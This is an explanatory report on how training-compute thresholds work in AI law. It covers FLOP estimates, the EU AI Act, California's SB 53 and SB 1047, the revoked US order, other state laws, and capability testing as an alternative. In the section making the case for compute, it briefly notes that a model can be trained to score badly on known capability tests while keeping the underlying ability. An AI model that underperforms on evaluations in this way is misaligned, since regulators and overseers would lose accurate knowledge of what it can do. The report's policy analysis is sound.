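# Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation and the Lower Threshold for Biological Sequence Models

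## What is training compute, and what does a threshold do?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, set in a law or regulation, above which a model's developer takes on additional duties. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, uses 10^26, as did a US executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The US order also set a threshold of 10^23, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, which records the order of units in DNA, RNA or proteins.

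Regulators want to know what a model can do and what harm might follow, but both are hard to measure. They use the operation count as a proxy, partly because a developer can calculate it before training starts.

### Counting operations

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that the computer stores as digits with an exponent (12.345 becomes 12345 × 10^-3). The US order and SB 53 also count operations on whole numbers, but this makes little difference while most training uses floating-point arithmetic.

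The abbreviation FLOP causes much confusion because chip makers advertise speed in FLOP per second, which people often shorten to "FLOPS". The thresholds discussed here count total operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's performance to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that many AI developers have used, which can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^25 would take roughly 53,000 of the chips running for a week, or about a thousand running for a year.

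A standard laptop would take 30 million years to perform 10^27 FLOP, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, so 10^25 FLOP would take it 300,000 years. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Jack Clark estimated that training would cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $69 million at 10^26. He assumed 2024 prices of $2 an hour for Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% efficiency. He then added 50% for bugs and failed runs, but his estimate leaves out salaries and earlier experiments.

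### From a model's size to its compute

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters, which a program combines with an input text to predict what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which average about four characters of English in Meta's Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on those models, divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Post-training is any training after that. Meta, for example, tuned the model on sample instructions with good answers, and then on human judgements about which of two answers was better. According to Heim and Koessler (2024), fine-tuning usually took around 1% as many operations as pretraining. The estimate below covers only pretraining, and people disagree about how much of the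 other training a developer has to count.

The estimate comes from following one token through one step of training. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter. The training program then compares the prediction with the token that really came next, and a backward pass works out how to change the parameters so as to shrink the error. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. The reason, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, sets out, is that the computer has to calculate how the error depends on the parameters and also how it depends on the inputs to each layer. So the backward pass adds four operations, for six in all. With N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is

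C ≈ 6ND

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate, and it is still standard. The largest part it leaves out is usually attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it, which takes more compute as the passage gets longer. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), ignored attention because it typically came to less than 10% of the total compute. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. For these, *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, takes N to be the number of parameters active per token.

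Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the Llama 3 models, is old by now, but it is a good worked example because Meta published both inputs to the compute estimate: 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25, but this is weak confirmation because Meta may well have used the same formula. Two other checks support the estimate. The *CWM* formula for attention adds only about 4%, given Llama's dimensions and the 8,000-token passages of its main pretraining stage. Meta also reports a configuration of 16,384 chips, each performing about 400 trillion useful operations per second (about 41% of the rated maximum). At that rate, training would take a plausible 67 days of uninterrupted running.

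The result is almost four times the EU's threshold and well under half of California's, so by this count the model meets the EU's compute criterion but not California's.

The table compares Llama with three other language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the figures for GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, and *UberWeb* gives those for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (FLOP) |
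|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, yet it took more than five times the compute to train, because Alibaba used 120 times as much text. A model that these laws treat as large may therefore be quite small to store and run. Developers have a reason to build such models, because training a small model for longer improves its performance relative to what it costs to run. Meta trained its smaller Llamas for much longer than made the best use of the training budget for this reason.

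Running a finished model also takes compute, called inference compute. Inference has no backward pass, so it takes about 2N operations per token, or about 8 × 10^11 for Llama 3.1 405B. Pistillo and colleagues point out that for a service with hundreds of millions of users, total inference compute can eventually exceed training compute. Thresholds on training compute do not count inference compute.

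### Scaling laws

Training compute is useful to a regulator mainly because it is related to how well models perform. The evidence for this starts with scaling laws, which are regularities observed across many training runs. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of widely different sizes and measured the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. When they matched model size and data sensibly to the available compute, loss fell as a power of compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by roughly 11%. Particular abilities are harder to predict. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and describes the abilities that appeared along the way: fluent conversation, then productive step-by-step reasoning, and later a leap in mathematics and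 cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, it was not at all clear beforehand that those abilities would arrive at those levels of loss. Developers can sometimes forecast a model's score on a single test. Meta predicted its largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, partly from training runs of no more than 10^22 FLOP, and the prediction was only slightly too low. But this method cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

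### What crossing the line means

Heim and Koessler divide a policymaker's task into five questions: which risks to counter, which models could pose them, what metric to use to identify those models, where to draw the line on that metric, and what to require of the models above it. The threshold is the answer to only the fourth question. It helps determine which models count as covered models under the law, and other provisions set the duties.

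Many of those duties involve disclosing information. The US order required developers to notify the government of large training runs, describe how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. These duties can apply even if the model turns out to be harmless.

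For that reason, Heim and Koessler describe the threshold as an "initial filter" and point to similar filters elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra obligations on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not they have been shown to harm those users.

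SB 53 uses "frontier model" as a defined term, although the name sounds like an assessment of quality. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), it covers models that are trained on broad data with more than 10^26 operations, produce general outputs, and can be adapted to many tasks. The EU's category, "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", is closer to a judgment about the model, but Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, only presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". Crossing the EU threshold therefore puts the burden of argument on the provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, reports that the provider may contest the classification by showing, from what the model can do, that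 it poses no systemic risk.

A model below a compute threshold is not necessarily safe either. The European Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. California's legislature wrote in SB 53, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed. Other laws apply regardless of compute. Copyright, privacy and discrimination problems arise with models of any size, and Heim and Koessler think most requirements on AI should not depend on training compute.

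Their defence of thresholds depends on keeping the consequences modest. They argue that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and less final the duties attached to it should be. A notification about a harmless model wastes some paperwork, but a law banning every model above 10^25 FLOP would need a far better measure of danger.

### Language models and biological sequence models

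Most of the debate about thresholds concerns language models trained on broad data, such as web pages, books, code and, increasingly, images and sound. American writers usually call these foundation models, and the EU calls them general-purpose AI models. A single model can draft a contract, fix a program or answer a question about virology because its training data included text on all of those subjects.

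A biological sequence model is trained on much narrower data than a language model. DNA and RNA can each be written as strings in a four-letter alphabet, with one letter for each chemical unit. Proteins need about twenty letters, one for each common amino acid. The developer trains the model on very large collections of these strings, having it either predict the next letter or fill in hidden letters. This method is close to language-model pretraining, and it works for a related reason. Living things with badly broken genes tend to leave no descendants, so the sequences found in nature are mostly ones that function, and a model that predicts them well has learned something about which sequences can function. Biologists use these models to judge whether a mutation is likely to damage a protein, or to propose new sequences for a laboratory to make and test. The output is usually a string of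 letters or a score, which takes some training in biology to use.

Some biological AI models are trained on other kinds of data, such as laboratory measurements or the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best known.

The 6ND estimate also works for many sequence models, with letters or short groups of letters as the tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of DNA would take 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the threshold in the US order. That is small for a language model; GPT-3, from 2020, took more than twice as much. On Clark's assumptions, a run of 10^23 FLOP would have cost about $70,000 in 2024, or a little over $100,000 with his allowance for failures. Many university laboratories could afford that. The scaling laws are harder to apply to sequence models. Kaplan and colleagues measured theirs on English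 text from the web, so their results don't show how fast a DNA model's error falls as compute grows, let alone what such a model becomes able to do.

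## Which laws use compute thresholds?

Lawmakers have written compute thresholds for general models, except in the US order's clause on biological sequence data. The consequences of crossing a threshold differ by law. The US order required any company with a model above the threshold to report to the government, whatever the model could do. Under the EU AI Act, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the company may rebut. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if it exceeded the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train.

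The table lists the main EU and US instruments.

| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Effect of crossing it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 | Automatic duty to report to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (introduced February 2024) | 10^26 | Safety duties, if training also cost over $100 million | Vetoed September 2024 |
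| EU AI Act, Article 51 (June 2024) | 10^25 | Presumption that the provider may rebut | In force |
| EU guidelines (July 2025) | 10^23 | Indication that a model is general-purpose, if it also generates language, images or video | In use, not binding |
| California SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | Automatic basic duties for foundation models; heavier ones if revenue exceeds $500 million | In force |
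| New York RAISE Act (December 2025) | 10^26 | Similar to SB 53 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 (July 2026) | 10^26 | Similar to SB 53, plus yearly audits of large developers | Enacted |

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden based the order's reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), the Secretary of Commerce had to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The definition was mostly qualitative. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.

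A company would have had trouble telling whether its model fitted that description, especially before training it. The order therefore instructed the Secretary to define technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary defined them, the reporting requirement applied to "any model" above the 10^26 threshold.

The order also set a threshold for hardware, measured in operations per second. Anyone who owned or acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report it if the machines were in a single data centre and had fast enough connections between them. At that maximum speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. At a more realistic 40% of the maximum, it would take about a month. The government would have known who was training the largest models and who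 had the machines to do so.

Under another clause, Commerce was to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The stopgap here covered models that both needed more than 10^26 operations to train and were trained on a cluster of the speed just described.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) listed it among 78 rescinded orders and memoranda and set no replacement threshold. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, the order's threshold of 10^26 is still the reference point for most state bills, and EU negotiators also used the order as a benchmark.

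### SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 adopted the 10^26 figure and added a cost threshold. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered a new model only if its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations and would have cost more than $100 million. The developer was to calculate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training.

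Clark's 2024 estimate put the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run at about $69 million, before any allowance for failed runs. At that price, a model would have needed nearly 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to reach the bill's $100 million minimum and be covered. The effective threshold would have kept rising as chips improved and $100 million bought more operations, without any change to the law. For models made by fine-tuning a covered model, the bill set lower limits of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million. The compute limit was the stricter of these two, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million at Clark's prices.

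SB 1047 would have imposed far more requirements on developers than the federal order did. Before training began, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, write a detailed safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have prohibited the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers would have had to assess that risk for each particular model, and the compute and cost figures only determined which developers had to make the assessment.

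Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, he objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. That objection applies to any compute threshold, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold. SB 53 differs mainly in imposing lighter duties. It focuses on disclosure and has no shutdown requirement or mandatory audit.

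### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. They bind the "provider", which is normally the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider has to work out whether its model is general-purpose and, if so, whether it poses systemic risk. Each question has its own compute figure, and the two figures differ in legal status.

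The Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of tasks, but gives no compute threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, added one in July 2025. Under its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission started from a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data, and it considers 10^23 FLOP typical for a model of that size. By the 6ND estimate, a billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so the Commission's standard for a "large" amount of data is high. The US threshold for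 biological sequence models is the same number, apparently by coincidence.

The draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22, according to the law firm Freshfields. The European Commission raised it to 10^23 because its examples of models below that level came from academic groups and research non-profits, and it did not think these models represented those the Act should cover.

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication, and the guidelines give examples of how it can mislead. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is above the threshold and produces text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. A weather model trained with the same compute does not meet the criteria because it generates neither language nor pictures from text. An unusually versatile model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose. The Commission will base its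 enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Providers of general-purpose models have to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release a model as open source can be exempt from some of these duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

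The higher figure, 10^25, is in the Act itself. Article 51 presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. Of the language models compared earlier, GPT-3, Chinchilla and Qwen3-8B fall between the two EU figures, and Llama 3.1 405B is above both.

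According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. A company that plans a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP may therefore have to notify the Commission before the run finishes. The provider may contest the classification in the same notification, for instance by trying to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This should become easier for models just above the threshold as the most advanced models improve.

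Contesting the classification does not delay the provider's extra duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider of its decision. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold. The duties are to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents, and to secure the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

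The European Commission may designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, include training compute, the number of parameters, and the quality or size of the data set. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission explained that a less advanced model might still pose systemic risk, for example by reaching very many people or gaining abilities from "scaffolding", the software that connects a model to tools and lets it work through long tasks. A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

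This power answers part of Newsom's objection because it lets the regulator act on a dangerous small model. But the Commission must first learn of the model and be able to assess it, and the provider has no duty to notify the Commission merely because its model might meet the criteria for designation.

The Commission also uses compute to determine when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. This happens if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes a fallback threshold that a company may use if it cannot find out or estimate the original figure. For a model with systemic risk, the fallback is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

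The EU amended the AI Act in June 2026 but kept the 10^25 presumption. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as it stood on July 27, 2026, marks no amendment to that article. The main changes concern "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act defines separately from general-purpose models. *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (Pala, 2026) reports that the amendments delay the rules for these systems, some until December 2027 and others until August 2028.

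On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models and demand access to their models. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The presumption helps a team of that size by leaving providers to notify the Commission and make the case for any exception. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

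### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, so its duties apply before the run finishes. The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run.

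A second test separates developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with little revenue that used 10^26 operations to train a model would be a frontier developer, but not a large one. A small subsidiary of a large technology company that did the same would be a large frontier developer, because its parent's revenue counts.

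Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. The developer must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It also may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

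Large frontier developers must do all of this and also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how they assess catastrophic risks, when they apply safeguards and how they protect unreleased models from theft. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state a summary, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before anyone else sees it.

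SB 53's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large developers. A smaller company that failed to publish its transparency report would be breaking the law but would face no fine under it. The revenue test therefore adds paperwork for large developers and also largely determines which companies the state can punish for a breach.

SB 53's basic duties apply to any developer that trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. The heavier duties depend on both compute and revenue. CSIS describes the law as covering only developers with revenue of at least $500 million, but that description leaves out the basic duties. The legislature said it wanted to monitor frontier models without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also directed a state department to review the definitions every year.

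An earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was closer to SB 1047. According to CSIS, it would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of at least $100 million. It would also have covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, if their compute cost at least $5 million. CSIS thinks the distillation rule was a response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable R1 model caused alarm in January 2025. A rule that names one technique may miss small models that developers make powerful in another way. The final text dropped both the distillation rule and the cost test, and adopted California's combination of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

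Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, the law keeps California's compute threshold and revenue tier. From 2028, it also requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and publish a summary of the result, which neither of the other states requires. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The three laws apply to any developer whose models are available to people in those states, so in practice they cover companies around the world.

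CSIS cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Both counts are probably too low, because many developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate the compute. Still, they suggest that the EU's presumption, set at 10^25, covered several times as many models as the American laws, set at 10^26.

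Michigan's HB 4668, which is still at an early stage according to CSIS, would measure spending on compute instead of counting operations. Its thresholds are more than $5 million spent on the model and more than $100 million on all of the developer's models over the previous year.

### South Korea and the US Congress

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also applies safety duties to AI systems whose cumulative training compute is above a threshold. The act leaves the threshold to a government decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP.

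The United States has no federal compute threshold for general models. President Trump's June 2026 executive order set up voluntary reviews of advanced models and uses classified benchmarking to decide which ones to include, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Two days after that order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, the draft would define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. A company below that figure would be exempt from even the basic duties, which California imposes at any level of revenue. A developer with more than $500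 million in revenue would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo at least two audits a year by federally licensed auditors, which is stricter than what Illinois requires.

The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. That could suspend much of what California, New York and Illinois have enacted. The draft's own transparency and audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. ArentFox Schiff reported that many observers did not expect the draft to get out of committee, given opposition from parts of the industry and from members of Congress, including the leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force.

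## Why compute rather than capability, cost or company size?

Industry and government mostly agree that the law should treat the most advanced AI systems as a separate category, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Agreeing on how to identify those systems is harder. Training compute is one of several possible measures, and even its defenders concede that some of the others are better indicators of danger.

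*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates thresholds by what they measure. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In American aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to talk someone through acquiring a biological weapon, at which a developer has to add safeguards. A compute threshold is a less direct measure of risk than either, because it measures only the computation used to train the model.

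Risk thresholds would be ideal, but nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably enough to use them, because there is little past data and a general-purpose model could cause harm in a vast number of ways. Testing what a model can do is easier, though it leaves out part of the risk, such as how many people are willing and able to misuse the model and how well society is prepared. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to decide how much risk they would accept, work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and base their decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use capability thresholds in their safety policies.

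### The case for compute

In 2024, Heim and Koessler called training compute the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve regulators' attention. Pistillo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. They argue that although compute is a crude proxy, it tracks risk reasonably well and has practical advantages that better measures lack.

Compute is linked to risk because more of it tends to lower a model's loss, a lower loss tends to make the model more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage in the wrong hands. Heim and Koessler add that people use capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily, so a failure affects more people. Every step from compute to harm is imprecise, and reasoning models have weakened the link further because they improve by working longer on each answer.

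A compute threshold may be harder to evade than a capability test. A developer that wants to stay below 10^26 FLOP has to train a smaller model or use less data, and with the same methods it will end up with a weaker model. With a capability test, the developer can train the model to do badly on known questions while it keeps the underlying ability. Pistillo and colleagues mention that companies might still evade a compute threshold by training several models below it and combining their outputs, or by moving their computing to a country with looser rules.

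Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will take before training it. A large run can tie up tens of thousands of chips, so they budget for it long in advance. They can then find out which rules will apply and protect the model from theft during training. A law that classified models by test results could not require that protection from the start, because there would be no results yet.

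Training compute takes little work to calculate and gives regulators a single number they can compare across different kinds of hardware, although the industry still has no standard method for counting it.

Outsiders can partly check how much compute a developer used for training. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they know which chips a customer used and for how long, and can estimate the number of operations without seeing the customer's code or data. This works less well for developers with their own data centres, and a bill alone doesn't show which chip-hours went to which training run. Some researchers have proposed chips that could report their own use. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* mentions that a compute threshold could also fit with rules on computing hardware. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how, when companies improved their models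 mainly by scaling up pretraining, regulators could track chips and energy use to see who was building the next generation.

A high threshold spares small developers because compute costs money. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra cost between $70 million and $290 million to develop, more than university groups and most start-ups can afford. But a fixed threshold exempts fewer small developers as compute gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite evidence that the computation a dollar buys on chips used for machine learning doubles about every 2.1 years. At that pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP, which Clark priced at $69 million in 2024, would cost about $2.5 million in 2034.

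### Testing what a model can do

Capability tests are the most serious alternative to compute thresholds. A test can catch a small model with dangerous skills and clear a large one without them. It can also reflect everything the developer did after pretraining, including techniques that add a lot of ability for little compute.

The US government took this approach in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute threshold. It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency makes that decision after consulting other officials.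 Only cyber capabilities count, so the order would not cover a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking.

A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two can choose those partners together. All of this is voluntary, and the order does not authorise mandatory licensing.

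Keeping the test secret stops developers from training a model to pass or fail it, but it leaves them uncertain about how their models will be judged. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the government will share its assessments only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for replying. The order also doesn't define a standard for the designation, so a developer has little basis for challenging one.

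Planning a release is harder too. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access, even though the scheme is voluntary. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group ARI, asserts that the administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified. If so, government review is less voluntary in practice than on paper. A developer that only has to compare a planned run with 10^26 FLOP faces much less uncertainty.

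A capability standard does not have to be secret. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a definition in consultation with companies. It would be based on capabilities relevant to the risks the law addresses and would change as models improve.

Even with an open standard, the tests themselves would still have weaknesses, which are described by both Heim and Koessler, and Pistillo and colleagues. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's score considerably. The questions may have leaked into the training data. Several competing tests may cover the same skill, so a developer can choose the most favorable one. Testers may miss a dangerous ability that better prompting or new tools could later bring out. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is especially difficult,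 because it takes scarce expertise and some of the relevant information is sensitive.

### Which models have to take the test?

A law based on capability tests must first specify which models developers have to test. It cannot require tests only for models with dangerous capabilities, because nobody knows which models those are until someone tests them.

Testing every model would avoid the problem but would be enormously expensive, since developers constantly release new and modified models and a thorough evaluation takes experts a lot of time. Letting developers choose which models to test is cheap, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that if a dangerous ability brings legal duties, developers will have an incentive to avoid investigating and disclosing it. EO 14409 has a similar weakness, because its framework depends on developers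 bringing their models to the government.

Capability testing therefore requires a rule for choosing which models to test, and that rule has to use information that is available early and costs little to collect. Heim and Koessler, as well as Pistillo and colleagues, propose using compute for this. The threshold identifies a small group of models, the developer evaluates them, and the results determine which safeguards those models need.

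Heim and Koessler see two purposes in the first step. The regulator learns about the models most likely to be dangerous, and companies have to spend money on finding out whether they are. Heim and Koessler would apply a few precautions, such as protection against theft, on the basis of compute alone, but let the company drop them if an evaluation shows they are unnecessary. They think the EU should apply its rules in this way, using compute to decide which models a provider has to evaluate and the results to decide how much it has to do about the risks.

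If the filter catches a harmless model, the evaluation corrects the mistake, though this takes some time and money. If the filter misses a dangerous model, nobody has to evaluate it, so the mistake may go unnoticed until the model does harm. The first-filter argument is therefore a good reply to the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, but a poor reply to the concern about dangerous small models, which Governor Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047. Lowering the threshold would catch more small models, but developers would have to carry out many more evaluations.

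### Parameters, cost and users

A first filter could use something other than compute, because other facts about a model or its developer are also available early. Heim and Koessler ranked eleven metrics in what they called a first pass, and the table largely follows their ranking for compute, parameters, capability tests and users. They did not rank training cost, revenue or research spending, so those rows are based on more general considerations.

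| Criterion | Known before training? | Cheap to measure? | Checkable by outsiders? | Close to risk? | Stable over time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Yes | Partly, from cloud records | Loosely | No, methods improve |
| Parameter count | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a copy of the model | Very loosely | No, designs change |
| Capability tests | No | No, if thorough | Partly, with access to the model | More closely | Partly, but tests wear out |
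| Training cost | Yes, as an estimate | Fairly | Partly, from invoices | Loosely | No, chips get cheaper |
| Developer revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Hardly | Fairly |
| AI research spending | Yes, as a budget | Fairly | Partly, from accounts | Loosely | Fairly |
| Number of users | No | Yes, except for open models | Partly | For some risks only | No, needs frequent updates |

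Parameter count is the easiest of these to check. Anyone with a copy of a model can count its parameters, but can't tell from the copy how much compute went into training it. But parameter count doesn't reflect the amount of training data, as compute does. Developers can also change the count without changing the model's abilities much, by choosing a mixture-of-experts design or by pruning, which removes parameters after training.

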